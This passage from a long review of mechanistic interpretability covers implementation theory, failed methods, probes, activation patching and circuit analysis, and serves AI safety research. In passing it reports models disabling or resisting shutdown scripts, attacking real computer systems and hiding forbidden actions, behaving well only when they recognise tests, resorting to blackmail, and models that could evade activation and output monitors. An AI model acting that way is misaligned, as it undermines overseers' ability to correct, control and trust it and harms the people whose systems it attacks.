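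Chalmers therefore requires the parts of a computation's state to correspond to separate parts of the physical system, and the right result to follow for every combination of their values. A rock cannot satisfy this. A system could still meet the requirement without really performing the computation if each part kept a record of all the others, but a system with three parts would triple in size at every step and be about 5 × 10^47 times as large after 100 steps. Chalmers admits that such a system is logically possible and should not count as performing the computation. He suggests requiring a uniform mechanism behind each step, but does not define such a mechanism.

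Bishop (2002), in *Counterfactuals cannot count*, defends a weaker version of Putnam's claim, in which a physical system only has to match the sequence of states a machine goes through during one limited run. Bishop is writing about whether computation could explain the mind. An interpretation of a neural network has to do more than match one run, because it is meant to predict what the network does with other inputs or after an intervention. Researchers can also run the kind of test that Chalmers requires. Kantamneni and Tegmark did so when they inserted activations for a different number into GPT-J to check what the model would have done with that number.

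Such tests do not remove every difficulty. An observer could calculate the intermediate results separately and list each one next to the pattern of activations that is supposed to represent it. The observer would then be crediting the network with calculations that were made to build the list. One remedy is to require a simple rule for translating activations into results, such as a fixed direction or circle. Chalmers does not include this requirement in his reply, and he doubts that anyone can draw an objective line between natural and unnatural groupings of states.

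Chalmers accepts that one system can carry out several computations at once, and that people choose which to describe. This does not make any of the descriptions false, but it leaves a practical problem for interpretability, because researchers have found several different algorithms that fit the same small network equally well.

### Convincing results that failed

The remaining arguments come from experience. Jonas and Kording tested whether standard neuroscience methods would explain a system people already understand, the MOS 6502 chip, which ran early Apple computers and games consoles. Other researchers had photographed the chip under a microscope and built a simulation of its 3,510 transistors. Jonas and Kording used the simulation to start *Donkey Kong*, *Space Invaders* and *Pitfall*, and recorded the state of every transistor.

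They first disabled the transistors one at a time, much as neuroscientists study the effects of brain damage. Disabling any one of 1,560 transistors stopped all three games from starting, while disabling any one of another 186 stopped only one game. The transistors perform simple functions such as addition, which a game may or may not need as it starts, but a researcher who did not know how the chip works might have concluded that it contains *Donkey Kong* transistors.

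The other methods were misleading in different ways. Some transistors were active mainly when the most recently displayed pixel had a certain brightness, but the ones Jonas and Kording examined had no direct role in setting that brightness. A method for tracing influence between regions of the chip correctly found that the registers, which store numbers, affect the accumulator, which holds results, but it missed the accumulator's effect on the registers. When the team reduced all the activity to six patterns, some matched the chip's clock and the signal that switches between reading and writing memory, but these matches did not explain how the chip processes information.

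Jonas and Kording blamed the methods rather than the chip, which engineers understand very well. They thought the results would have meant more if they had been able to make the chip repeat one operation, or had known to look for circuits that add. Researchers who study neural networks can often do both. They choose the input, and for modular addition they knew which mathematics to look for. But they also disable components and look for activity that matches a concept, as Jonas and Kording did, so they can make the same mistakes.

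Another well-known failure involved saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that supposedly mattered most to a network's decision. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) pointed out in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* that a map showing what one network has learned should look different for a network that hasn't learned it. They took trained image classifiers and replaced their weights with random numbers, starting with the last layer and working back to the first. Separately, they shuffled the labels of the training images and trained new networks until they had memorised more than 95% of the wrong labels. These networks could only guess the labels of new images.

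The maps from two popular methods, Guided Backpropagation and Guided GradCAM, stayed almost the same however many layers the team randomised. A simple program that outlines the edges in an image, without using a network, produced very similar pictures. Two other methods, plain gradients and GradCAM, passed the tests. Integrated gradients gave a mixed result. After the team had randomised several blocks of layers, its map of a bird still looked enough like a bird that someone judging by eye could have taken it for a genuine explanation, but it no longer agreed with the original map on which pixels counted for or against the decision.

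Hendrycks and Hiscott use this study as evidence against saliency maps in general, which goes too far, since some methods passed its test. Binder, Weber and colleagues later criticised the test itself in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (2022). They showed that maps made of pure noise get excellent scores, because two random maps never resemble each other. They also noted that randomising only the later layers leaves the earlier ones intact, so an accurate map should still leave out anything the earlier layers ignore, such as the surface of a lake.

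Binder and colleagues then tested the methods differently, by blurring parts of an image and measuring the effect on the network's output. Guided Backpropagation was clearly better than plain gradients at picking out the parts that mattered. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that the results of the randomisation tests depend on the task. When images contained several objects and only one determined the label, both Guided Backpropagation and plain gradients highlighted the right object, and their maps for a random network looked different. A method that fails Adebayo and colleagues' test may therefore still be useful. But a map that looks the same for a trained and a random network is not evidence of what the trained one has learned.

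Hendrycks and Hiscott list similar disappointments with language models. Researchers found a neuron in BERT, an early language model, that seemed to respond to one kind of sentence, but in another collection of texts it responded most strongly to a different kind. In 2023, a team at DeepMind spent months finding the components that Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion weights, used for one task, but the components performed worse when the team slightly changed the task's format. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues found that partly random sparse autoencoders scored 0.87 for interpretability, against 0.90 for fully trained ones.

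Hendrycks and Hiscott conclude from this record that the field should assume mechanistic interpretability will not succeed. The record justifies distrust of any interpretation supported mainly by looking right, but it is weaker evidence against interpretations that have passed demanding tests. Researchers discovered most of these failures by trying new data, changing the task or randomising the network, so the interpretations could be refuted. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) recommends routinely comparing results with those from randomised networks.

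### Impossible or only difficult

Of these arguments, only Putnam and Searle's would, if sound, show that every interpretation must fail. If a network did not implement any one computation more than another, no interpretation of it could be correct. Chalmers's reply is strong enough to reject that conclusion for neural networks, whose parts researchers can change one at a time.

The compression argument would rule out an explanation of a whole language model that is short, complete and perfectly faithful. To refute the ambitious view, sceptics would also have to show that a complete explanation cannot be divided into parts that people can understand separately. They might do so by finding that large models depend on what Ayonrinde and Jaburi call alien concepts, but neither the size of the weights nor the proofs about short explanations show that they do.

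The other arguments show only that interpretation is difficult. Given the results on circuit search, researchers should not expect a fast method that works on every network. They also should not trust a result just because it looks convincing, given the failures of saliency maps and brain-style analysis.

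## The case that partial understanding is enough

Some researchers accept that a complete explanation of a large language model may be out of reach, and argue that nobody needs one. A developer may want to know why a model deleted a file without permission, or to get a warning when a model starts deceiving its user. Neither requires explaining unrelated abilities, such as how the model conjugates French verbs. These researchers trust an interpretation when it helps with a task whose outcome people can measure. The interpretability teams at Google DeepMind and Anthropic both used to aim for complete reverse-engineering but have moved towards this view.

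### DeepMind's change of course

*A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, by Nanda, Engels and colleagues, announced in December 2025 that DeepMind's team had given up the goal of completely reverse-engineering neural networks. Nanda changed his mind despite having led the analysis of the transformer that adds modulo 113, the ambitious view's best example. The team does not claim that the old goal is impossible, but calls it one bet among several and thinks most additional researchers would achieve more by working on other approaches.

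Each of the team's more focused projects now starts from a "North Star", a goal for future AI systems such as detecting when they are deceptive. Nobody can test a method on models that don't exist yet, so the researchers choose a proxy task, which has a measurable result on today's models and should track progress towards the goal. For deception, they might try to catch a model lying about whether it faked some tests. A proxy task can also measure understanding, as in an auditing game, where researchers search a model for a hidden objective that a developer has deliberately trained into it.

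The team gave two kinds of reasons. First, models had begun to do things worth explaining for safety's sake, such as recognising that they are in a test. Second, progress towards full understanding had disappointed the team. Sparse autoencoders left a large part of the activations unexplained, and bigger ones kept finding concepts that smaller ones had missed. Models had also started to reason at length and use outside tools, which made their behaviour harder to trace. The team's impression is that networks have some clear structure, which accounts for the main factors in their behaviour, and a long tail of messy rules of thumb that also matter. Researchers have succeeded mostly with the clear structure and have made little progress on the rest.

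Timing also matters to the argument. The team wants its work to be useful within about ten years, and gives particular weight to the possibility that AI will match general human abilities within two to five years. It concedes that someone who is confident this will take much longer would feel less urgency.

The team also recommends trying the simplest method first, even if it doesn't involve a model's internals. In one of its experiments, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro was solving maths problems in a computer terminal when it learned that it would be shut down before it finished. Sometimes it disabled the shutdown script. The researchers read the model's written reasoning, without examining its activations, and found signs that two conflicting instructions had confused it. When they added to the prompt that the shutdown took priority over everything else, the model always complied. This explanation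 may not extend to other models, though, since the research group Palisade later found that some of OpenAI's Codex models occasionally resisted shutdown even with this instruction.

### Simple probes against sparse autoencoders

The team came to value proxy tasks because of its work on sparse autoencoders. It spent much of 2024 on the autoencoders, hoping they would turn any activation into a list of understandable features. It measured progress by how closely an autoencoder could reproduce the original activations with only a few features active. The scores improved, but nobody could say how useful a smaller error was. So the team compared the features with linear probes, a much simpler tool.

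A probe is a small classifier that researchers train on a model's activations, leaving the model itself unchanged. To detect harmful intent, they collect prompts labelled harmful or harmless, run the model on them and record its activations at a chosen layer. If h is this list of activations, a linear probe computes

score = w · h + b

where w is a list of weights, one for each activation, and b is a constant. A standard formula, 1/(1 + e^(−score)), turns the score into a probability. Training adjusts w and b until harmful prompts get high probabilities and harmless ones get low probabilities.

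Suppose there were just two activations, and training had set the weights to 1 and −2 and the constant to −0.5. A prompt with activations of 3 and 1 would score 3 − 2 − 0.5 = 0.5, which corresponds to a probability of 62%. A prompt with activations of 1 and 2 would score −3.5, or 3%. A real probe does the same calculation with thousands of activations.

A probe can take the activity of each sparse autoencoder feature as its input instead of h. Researchers can limit the probe to a few features so that a person can read what its decision depends on. The DeepMind team expected sparse autoencoder features to make the probe more robust. An ordinary probe might rely on accidental patterns in the training prompts, but a feature that really represented harmful intent should also work on unfamiliar prompts.

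The prediction was wrong. *Negative Results for Sparse Autoencoders on Downstream Tasks*, a progress update from March 2025, reported that an ordinary linear probe detected harmful intent almost perfectly, even on prompts unlike those in its training data. A probe that used a single feature did much worse. One with about 20 features could fit the training data but was clearly worse than the ordinary probe on the unfamiliar prompts. Training the sparse autoencoder on chat conversations closed only about half the gap.

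Results elsewhere were mixed. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* mentions similarly poor results from using features to make a model forget something. It also cites a study by Nguyen and colleagues in which features seemed better for detecting personal information, but did worse on English-only data. The team still recommends sparse autoencoders for finding things nobody thought to look for. For example, two researchers using them to study made-up answers came across features that seemed to respond to whether the model knew facts about a person or thing. When they changed these features, the model invented answers to questions it normally declined, or declined easy questions.

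The harmful-intent result is therefore evidence against using those sparse autoencoders to detect a concept that researchers can already label. It is weaker evidence about whether the features are real, because a good probe shows that the activations contain the information, but not whether the model uses it.

Probes have remained competitive since then. Zhou, Venhoff and colleagues (2026) trained them to detect five kinds of misaligned behaviour and tested them on conversations from other sources. The probes did about as well as a strong language model acting as a judge. Their AUROC score was 0.935, which means that a probe given one misaligned and one harmless conversation would rate the misaligned one as more suspicious about 93.5% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

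### Anthropic's new priorities

Lindsey's *Interpretability team priorities update* (3 December 2026) described a shift at Anthropic similar to the one DeepMind had announced a year earlier. The team had mainly aimed to understand networks fully by breaking them into interpretable components and describing how these interact. It now concentrates more on work likely to help with AI safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Its two main applications are monitoring misaligned reasoning that a model does not put into words, and tracing the causes of unwanted behaviour. The team also continues basic research on how models think and how they generalise from their training.

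Much of the urgency comes from models getting better at solving problems without writing down their reasoning. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much more capable of this than earlier Claude models, and that OpenAI found the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra less useful for monitoring than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. This trend threatens simple methods like the one that worked for DeepMind in the shutdown experiment. If a model's reasons no longer appear in its text, researchers may have to look for them in its activations. One of Anthropic's tools for this is the Jacobian lens, which Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026) describe in *Circuits Updates* as a way to read out the concepts a model represents at its intermediate layers.

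Recent incidents have added to the demand. Claude and other AI systems have attacked real people's computer systems and tried to hide actions they were not allowed to take. To explain such an incident, investigators need to know what information and reasoning led the model to act as it did. They can change the context, rerun the model many times, and compare the activations. *深度解读｜Anthropic可解释性研究转向* (2026), an account of the update on the Chinese news site Sina, reports that AI agents have also made some early progress in locating components connected with misaligned behaviour.

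The same article reports that Anthropic does not yet consider monitoring of activations reliable enough to be a main safeguard, although it can catch problems that other monitoring misses. Anthropic also could not identify a single root cause in its assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents. It found that what it calls biased reasoning had decreased across its models over time, and suggested that changes to their training were responsible. This may be enough to guide the next round of training, but it falls well short of tracing the behaviour from input to output.

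### Explanations at several levels

Philosophers of science give some support to the view that a partial account is enough. Williams and colleagues think that no single level of description is the true one, and that the best level depends on whether a researcher wants to control a network's outputs, understand how it generalises or detect deception. Similarly, someone studying a brain circuit can treat a nerve cell's firing as a simple event and leave the channels in the cell's membrane to other researchers.

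Williams and colleagues also argue that a serious explanation doesn't have to come from inside the network, since unusual mistakes can help show which algorithm it uses. By this standard, the shutdown experiment was reasonable explanatory work.

Scientists also use idealisations, which are descriptions they know are partly false. The ideal gas law treats molecules as points that do not attract each other. For carbon dioxide at 0°C and normal pressure, it gives the volume to within 1%. At the same temperature and about 35 times the pressure, the gas turns into a liquid, which the law cannot describe. Engineers can rely on the law because they know what it leaves out and when that matters.

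Researchers usually don't know where their interpretations of language models fail. The simplified account of modular addition is close to an exception, because researchers could compare it with the network on every possible input. For a large model, someone who ignores the long tail of messy rules may not know which situations trigger them. Philosophy therefore gives good reason to accept incomplete explanations, but only if researchers also find out where those explanations fail.

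### Useful without being correct

A method can work even when the explanation of why it works is wrong. Suppose most of the harmful prompts used to train a probe came from one internet forum, and the probe detects the forum's slang. It will do well on other prompts from the forum, and its developers may conclude that they have found the model's representation of harmful intent. They will discover the mistake only when the probe misses a harmful request written without the slang.

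*How useful is mechanistic interpretability?*, an earlier dialogue between researchers, raises a subtler version of this problem. Researchers had found a neuron that became active on French text. One participant objected that the neuron might do something nobody could explain, but only when the text was in French. The label "French neuron" would then predict quite well when the neuron is active, but miss most of what it does.

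The DeepMind team's favourite example comes from Anthropic's pre-release tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5, in which the rate of misaligned behaviour had dropped to 0%. The model had become much better at recognising tests and was choosing the most ethical action in order to pass. Lindsey's team compared the model's activations on two contrasting prompts to obtain a steering vector, a direction in activation space that was supposed to represent awareness of being tested. When they subtracted it from the model's activations, the rate rose to about 8%. Sparse autoencoders did no better than this vector, despite years of work on them.

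The team only partially understood how the model recognised tests, but still learned something that the ordinary tests had hidden. However, the 8% measures hidden misalignment only if the team interpreted the steering vector correctly. If the vector also contained concepts connected with good behaviour, subtracting it might have caused the misalignment rather than revealed it. The DeepMind team mentions a similar possibility but doubts that it explains the result. It also asks whether the model was recognising tests or simply fictional scenarios. In some of the experiments the model resorted to blackmail, but Lindsey's team found several other steering vectors that stopped it from mentioning tests without making it do so.

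One way to investigate would be to subtract the same direction in situations that the model already treats as real. If misbehaviour rose there too, the intervention would probably be adding something harmful. This experiment would test the explanation as well as the effect. Such a test matters less for a probe that only has to flag conversations for a person to read, as long as its error rate stays the same. But researchers who use a method to estimate how a model would behave in new circumstances need a reason to think that the explanation will still apply.

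### Problems nobody has tested for

A method's record on known problems is weak evidence of how well it finds problems nobody has noticed. Anthropic's audits of its models before the cybersecurity incidents gave no warning of misalignment that severe. Anthropic has since added tests for similar behaviour, including a hacking exercise that the model can solve only by going beyond what it is allowed to do. These tests will help if the same problem comes back, but it is unknown whether they would reveal a different one.

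The DeepMind team is aware of the danger and gives the example of a lie detector that catches a model only when its reasoning contains something like "I should lie now". Such a detector could get a perfect score on a benchmark of such cases and still fail on a model that deceives strategically. The team advises researchers to keep asking how their proxy task could differ from the real goal. *Balancing Rigor and Utility*, a review of the team's proposal, objects that this advice doesn't specify who should check, when, or how they would notice that a proxy no longer matched the real goal.

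Incomplete explanations may also leave out the most important abilities. In *How useful is mechanistic interpretability?*, one participant estimated that an explanation covering less than 98% of GPT-4's performance, measured from a baseline of simple word statistics, would describe a model no better than GPT-3.5. Most of a model's score comes from things that weaker models can also do, such as basic grammar, so an explanation could cover 90% of the performance without covering any dangerous abilities. Another participant replied that the difference between the two models probably lies in a few crucial places, so researchers may not need to explain everything else. They would still need to identify those places.

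Nanda accepts much of this. Nanda's *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* (2025) argues that methods based on internals are unlikely to detect deception reliably on their own. Researchers can find evidence of deception, but showing that there is none is much harder because they may have missed the relevant part of the model. Asked about robust guarantees in *Interview Neel Nanda on the race to read AI minds*, Nanda answered, "I just don't see a realistic world where we understand enough". Nanda instead proposes combining several imperfect safeguards, including some that use only a model's outputs, in the hope that they fail in different cases. How much protection this gives depends on whether they do. Monitoring activations might catch a model that had learned to keep signs of deception out of its text, but such a model could also evade both kinds of monitoring.

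### Whether basic research pays off later

Researchers who favour deeper understanding reply that practical goals are a poor guide to important discoveries. A commenter on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* asked readers to imagine Newton or Darwin having to predict how their theories would change the world before developing them, and then considering only plans that would work within ten years. Another commenter answered that the vast majority of progress comes from small improvements.

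The Sonnet 4.5 experiment gives some support to the first commenter. According to the DeepMind team, it started when someone in Lindsey's group wondered what would happen if they steered the model towards thinking it was in real use. There was no proxy task at the start. The group generally explores first, then uses measurable tasks to check its conclusions. In another of its projects, researchers began with the vague question of what the "Assistant" character in a chatbot is, and experimented for a month or two before they found a direction that seemed to represent it. They then had their first practical question, which was whether strengthening this direction could make a model harder to manipulate.

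DeepMind's researchers agree that some of the field should do curiosity-driven work but disagree about how much. They think it already attracts too many people because researchers enjoy it. They point out that Lindsey's group has early access to new models, where interesting discoveries are easier to make, but they suggest that others explore for a fixed period, ideally about two weeks, and then look for a task that could confirm their findings.

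Two weeks is very short for explaining a whole network, and the ambitious programme may be doing better than DeepMind expected. Cammarata, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, argues that researchers can now understand most neurons in models with up to trillions of parameters, which would remove one of the main reasons for abandoning the programme. The DeepMind team would welcome such a result but wants ambitious research to succeed on practical tasks too. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap*, a blogger's critique, warns that this requirement favours whatever beats simpler methods over whatever produces understanding. Whether it does depends largely on the task. Detecting harmful prompts rewards any pattern that happens to work, while predicting the effects of untried interventions favours researchers who have the mechanism right.

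## Whether experiments on components show what they do

A probe can find information that the network never uses. Millière and Buckner, in *Interventionist Methods for Interpreting Deep Neural Networks*, compare this to throwing block letters that spell a word into a pond. Someone with the right equipment might work out the word from the ripples, but the pond does not represent it. By the standard they adopt, a pattern of activations represents something only if it carries information about that thing, affects the network's behaviour in a way that matters to the task, and can be wrong about it.

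*Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 138 studies, gives a simple example. A network has three activations, and its output is the sum of the second and third. Input A produces the activations (2, 0, 1) and input B produces (0, 0, 0), so the outputs are 1 and 0. The first activation separates the two inputs most clearly, and a probe would rely on it, but it has no effect on the output.

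*A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (Wu, Geiger and colleagues, 2024) cites a study of the language model GPT-2 XL in which activations that correlated strongly with a concept had little or no effect on tasks that use the concept. Researchers therefore intervene, changing components and observing the effects. Millière and Buckner borrow an account of causation from the philosophy of science in which X directly causes Y if some change to X would alter Y while everything else stays fixed.

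### Activation patching

The most common intervention, activation patching, copies an activation from one run of a model into another. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, explain it with a model that knows where famous landmarks are:

1. Run the model on the clean prompt, "The Eiffel Tower is in", and store the activation of one component.
2. Run it on a corrupted prompt, "The Colosseum is in", which it completes with "Rome".
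3. Run the corrupted prompt again, but replace the component's activation with the stored one.

If the model now answers "Paris", the component probably matters for recalling the location. Researchers usually measure how far the answer moves:

recovery = (patched − corrupted) / (clean − corrupted)

Each term can be the probability the model gives to the clean prompt's answer. In an example from *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023), a model completed a sentence about the Space Needle with "Seattle" with a probability of 0.923. Adding random noise to the embeddings of the landmark's name lowered the probability to 0.001. If restoring one component's clean activation then raised it to 0.462, the recovery would be (0.462 − 0.001) / (0.923 − 0.001), or 0.5.

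A component's score depends on how it interacts with other components, so a score of 0.5 does not mean that it does half of the computation. Two components would both score 1 if patching either one alone could restore the answer, and both might score 0 if restoring the answer required patching both. The score also depends on the choice of corrupted prompt. The Eiffel Tower and the Colosseum are both in European capitals, so a component that only narrows the answer to European capitals would have the same activation in both runs, and patching it would change nothing.

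Researchers can also do the reverse, inserting activations from the corrupted prompt into a run on the clean prompt. This tests whether the model needs a component, while the first version tests whether the component is enough to restore the answer.

### A circuit for choosing the right name

In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) used such interventions on GPT-2 small, an OpenAI model with 12 layers of 12 attention heads, to explain how it completes sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The right answer is "Mary", the indirect object. The model can find it by identifying the names, ruling out the one that occurs twice and giving the other.

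The team generated sentences from 15 templates and measured the right name's lead, which is its score minus the score of the repeated name. The average lead was 3.56, and a lead of that size makes the right name about 35 times as likely as the repeated one. GPT-2 small scored the right name above the repeated one in 99.3% of sentences, but gave it an average probability of only 49% because other words were possible too. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) reports an accuracy of 79.7% on its own prompts.

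Wang and colleagues worked backwards from the output using path patching, which changes what an attention head sends to one chosen later component but not what it sends to other heads. They took the replacement activations from sentences with three different names, where neither of the first two is clearly the right answer. They arrived at a circuit of 26 heads in seven groups.

| Kind of head | What it appears to do |
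|---|---|
| Previous token | Records which token came just before the current one |
| Duplicate token | Signals at the second "John" that the name has occurred before, and where |
| Induction | Provides the same signal by another route, using the previous token heads |
| S-inhibition | Steers the name movers' attention away from "John", the subject |
| Name mover | Copies the name it attends to, usually "Mary", to the output |
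| Negative name mover | Lowers the score of the name it attends to |
| Backup name mover | Copies the name if the ordinary name movers are missing |

The team tested each description separately. To see whether the three name movers copy names in general, they calculated from the weights what each head would write if it attended only to a given name. That name was among the five highest-scoring tokens more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head. When they patched the signal from the four S-inhibition heads, the name movers attended more to the first "John", as expected if the description is correct.

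The researchers then replaced the activations of every head outside the circuit with averages from the three-name sentences. The circuit kept 87% of the lead. The feed-forward layers also contributed to this result. The researchers left them all running, and the model could not do the task when they removed every feed-forward layer after the first.

The circuit did worse on a test of completeness. If nothing important is missing from it, removing the same heads from the circuit and from the whole model should do similar damage to both. It did when the team removed random sets of heads or entire groups. But when they searched for the sets that produced the largest difference, they found some whose removal left a gap of up to 3.09 between the circuit's lead and the model's, or 87% of the original lead. The rest of the model could evidently do much of what the circuit was supposed to explain.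 A smaller circuit without the backup and negative heads also came closer to the full model's lead than the 26-head circuit did, so closeness to that lead is not enough to identify the right circuit among several for the same task.

When the team removed all three name movers, the lead fell by only 5%, because the backup heads took over. Someone who had tried only this ablation might have concluded that the name movers hardly matter. Wang and colleagues suspect the backups come from dropout, a training method that randomly disables parts of a network.

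The circuit did help the researchers predict a mistake. If the model relies on detecting the repeated name, repeating both names should cause errors. The researchers added a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" in the middle, and the model ranked the wrong name higher in 23.4% of cases, up from 0.7%. When the added sentence mentioned John instead, the rate was 0.4%. They admitted that someone could have thought of this trick without the circuit, but the prediction still tested the circuit because it could have failed.

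### Matching a network to an algorithm

Causal abstraction is a stricter way of saying that a network carries out an algorithm. Interventions on the algorithm and on the network must have matching effects. Wu and colleagues use a two-step algorithm for the same task:

1. Determine whether the repeated name came first or second at the start of the sentence.
2. Output the name in the other position.

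For "Mary and John … John", step 1 gives "second" and step 2 outputs "Mary". For "Alice and Tom … Alice", step 1 gives "first" and step 2 outputs "Tom". If a researcher runs the algorithm on the Mary sentence but inserts the result of step 1 from the Alice sentence, it outputs the second name, "John". If the network works this way, it should also answer "John" when the researcher swaps in the activation that supposedly holds the result of step 1. This is a demanding prediction, because neither sentence would normally lead to that answer.

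Interchange-intervention accuracy is the percentage of such swaps after which the network gives the answer the algorithm predicts. At 100%, the algorithm faithfully explains the network's behavior under the interventions tested, though not necessarily under others.

The result of step 1 may be spread over many neurons. Distributed alignment search, which Wu and several of the same colleagues developed, therefore uses training to find a direction in activation space for which the swaps work. In GPT-2 small, the best direction in the residual stream after layer 8 (counting from 0) reached 70% accuracy, compared with 4% for the best direction in that layer's feed-forward neurons. Accuracy was about 11% just before layer 8 and 48% at the output of its attention stage, so the attention heads seem to add most of the information in that layer.

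No single head in the layer scored above 0%. The two heads that Wang and colleagues had identified as S-inhibition heads together scored less than 20%, and Wu and colleagues needed all the heads to recover the full signal. Information about the repeated name's position is therefore more spread out across heads than a list of specialised heads suggests.

Causal scrubbing, which Redwood Research introduced in 2022, also tests what an explanation leaves out. The researcher states which properties of the input matter to each part of the network. A program then replaces each part's activations with activations from other inputs that share those properties. If only the position of the repeated name matters to some component, its activation can come from any sentence with the repeated name in that position, whatever the names are. If the explanation is right, the network should perform as well as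 before with all these replacements made at once. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, point out that the method treats every path through the network separately, which often makes it impractical. At each of GPT-2 small's 12 layers, a path can go through one of 12 attention heads or skip them all, which already allows 13^12 (about 23 trillion) paths.

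Causal abstraction can also match a network to an algorithm that the network does not implement. Distributed alignment search looks only for directions, but the basic definition allows more complex translations between activations and the algorithm's variables. Sutter and colleagues (2025) proved in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that, without the restriction to directions and under reasonable assumptions, some translation will match any network to any algorithm. They reached 100% interchange-intervention accuracy on the indirect-object task using language models with random weights, which could not do the task.

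This is possible because a flexible translation can carry out the computation itself. A random network still produces different activations for different sentences, so a translation could in principle identify the sentence from them, run the algorithm, and pick an activation that happens to lead to the required answer. Putnam's argument about the rock raised a similar problem, with a similar remedy. A high score means little unless the translation is simple, and researchers should check how well the same kind of translation does on a random network.

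### A patch that opens an unused route

Patching along even a simple direction can give a misleading result. In the three-activation network of Lamsiyah and colleagues, the third activation normally accounts for the whole difference between the outputs for A and B. Suppose a researcher searches for a direction that changes the output and finds one that combines the first two activations equally. Patching along this direction replaces their average without changing the difference between them. The average is 1 for A and 0 for B, so patching from A into B changes B's activations to (1, 1, 0).

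| What is copied from A into B | Activations afterwards | Output |
|---|---|---|
| First activation | (2, 0, 0) | 0 |
| Second activation | (0, 0, 0) | 0 |
| First and second activations in full | (2, 0, 0) | 0 |
| Only the average of the first two | (1, 1, 0) | 1 |
| Third activation | (0, 0, 1) | 1 |

Patching along the combined direction gives a perfect recovery score, even though the third activation never changes. The first activation differs between the two inputs but doesn't affect the output. The patch moves part of that difference into the second activation, which does affect the output but is normally 0 for both inputs. Makelov and colleagues call a direction like the first activation's disconnected and one like the second's dormant.

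A successful patch causes the new output, but it doesn't show that the unmodified network uses the same route. Removing a component can lead to the opposite mistake, because the removal may have little effect even if the network normally uses that component. In GPT-2 small, for example, backup heads can compensate for heads that are removed.

Makelov and colleagues found the same pattern in GPT-2 small. They studied the feed-forward stage of layer 8, which had seemed to play no significant part in the indirect-object task. It has 3,072 neurons but writes to a stream with only 768 entries, so at least three quarters of the dimensions of its activity cannot affect anything later. Using distributed alignment search, they found a direction along which patching removed 46.7% of the right name's lead over the wrong one. The effect shrank to 13.5% when they removed the part of the direction that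 cannot affect anything later. Patching all of the layer's neurons together increased the lead by 8%.

Researchers even found a direction with a stronger effect after replacing the layer's weights with random numbers, which is good evidence that the effect does not depend on anything the layer learned. They expect such directions to exist in most feed-forward layers between two components that communicate through the residual stream.

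Wu and colleagues replied that "illusion" is the wrong word, since these are facts about how activations are arranged. They also thought the evidence was weak, because patching along the direction changed the model's answer in only 4.2% of cases, which they would count as finding nothing. The drop in the lead makes the effect look larger than it is, because a model can lose half of a tiny lead and still choose the same name. Makelov and colleagues had defended their measure by arguing that several components often contribute to an answer, so three with an effect this large would change it.

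Wu and colleagues also argued that the test for illusions can reject a correct explanation. Their example was a small network, taken from Makelov and colleagues' paper, that copies its input to its output. Patching along the activation that carries the signal, from an input of 5 into an input of 1, changes the output to 5. When they removed the disconnected part of this direction, the output was only 1.8. However, their calculation left the remaining direction shorter than before, and rescaling it to full length, as Makelov and colleagues did in their experiments, gives 5 again. The rescaled test would also accept the misleading direction in this network, because the network has one output and removing the disconnected part therefore leaves only one possible direction. The example is too small to show which side is right about the test.

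The two teams disagree less about GPT-2 small than their wording makes it seem. Neither thinks the model normally uses this feed-forward stage to convey the position of the repeated name, and both found that information in the residual stream.

### How the ablation changes the score

Wang and colleagues' figure of 87% also depends on how they removed the rest of the model. Miller and colleagues list six choices researchers have to make, including whether to remove whole components or only the connections between them, and whether to replace activations with zeros, averages or values from another prompt. They compared seven earlier studies and found that no two had made the same choices.

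Varying the method for the indirect-object circuit gave some scores above 100% and others below 0%. A score above 100% means the circuit favours the right name more strongly than the full model does, and a negative score means it favours the wrong name. Removing connections gave higher scores than removing components, while removing activity at every token gave lower scores than removing it only where it was not part of the circuit. The version that best matched Wang and colleagues' hypothesis, which removed connections at specific tokens, had a median score well above 100%.

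The score also depends on how it is averaged. If the full model's leads on two sentences are 4 and 0.1, and the circuit's are 3 and 0.5, comparing the averages gives 85%. But the circuit recovers 75% of the lead on the first sentence and 500% on the second, and the average of those percentages is almost 290%. Wang and colleagues compared averages. Miller and colleagues found that scores for individual sentences varied widely, with a few in the tens of thousands of percent. The circuit matches the model fairly well on average but poorly on many individual sentences, a serious weakness in the explanation that an average alone doesn't show.

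Some of the disagreement between methods is legitimate. Miller and colleagues studied a tiny transformer that other researchers had built to follow a known program. The program calculates what share of the characters so far are the letter x. One connection in the transformer carries only the position of each token. Positions are the same in every input of the same length, so replacing the connection's activation with one from another such input changes nothing. Replacing it with zeros, however, destroys information that the program needs. Whether the connection belongs to the circuit depends on whether keeping track of position counts as part of the task.

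In GPT-2 small, replacing a component's output with its average over similar sentences preserves the information that a name should come next, so it tests only how the model chooses between names. Replacing the output with zeros also removes whatever makes the model produce a name. A faithfulness score should therefore state whether the circuit is meant to explain only the choice between names or also why the model produces a name at all.

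### Where a fact is and where an edit works

If patching could find where a model stores a fact, the layers it identifies should be the best place to change that fact. Hase and colleagues tested this on 652 facts that GPT-J completed correctly. They measured how much of the right answer's probability returned when they restored the feed-forward activations around each layer. They then used ROME, a method that changes the weights of one feed-forward layer, to make the model give a false answer, such as that a university in Madrid is in Sweden.

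Facts that patching located more strongly at layer 6 were not easier to change by editing that layer. The correlation between patching effect and editing success was slightly negative there, at −0.13, and close to zero at most other layers. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in how well the edits worked, and adding the patching results raised this to only 94.8%.

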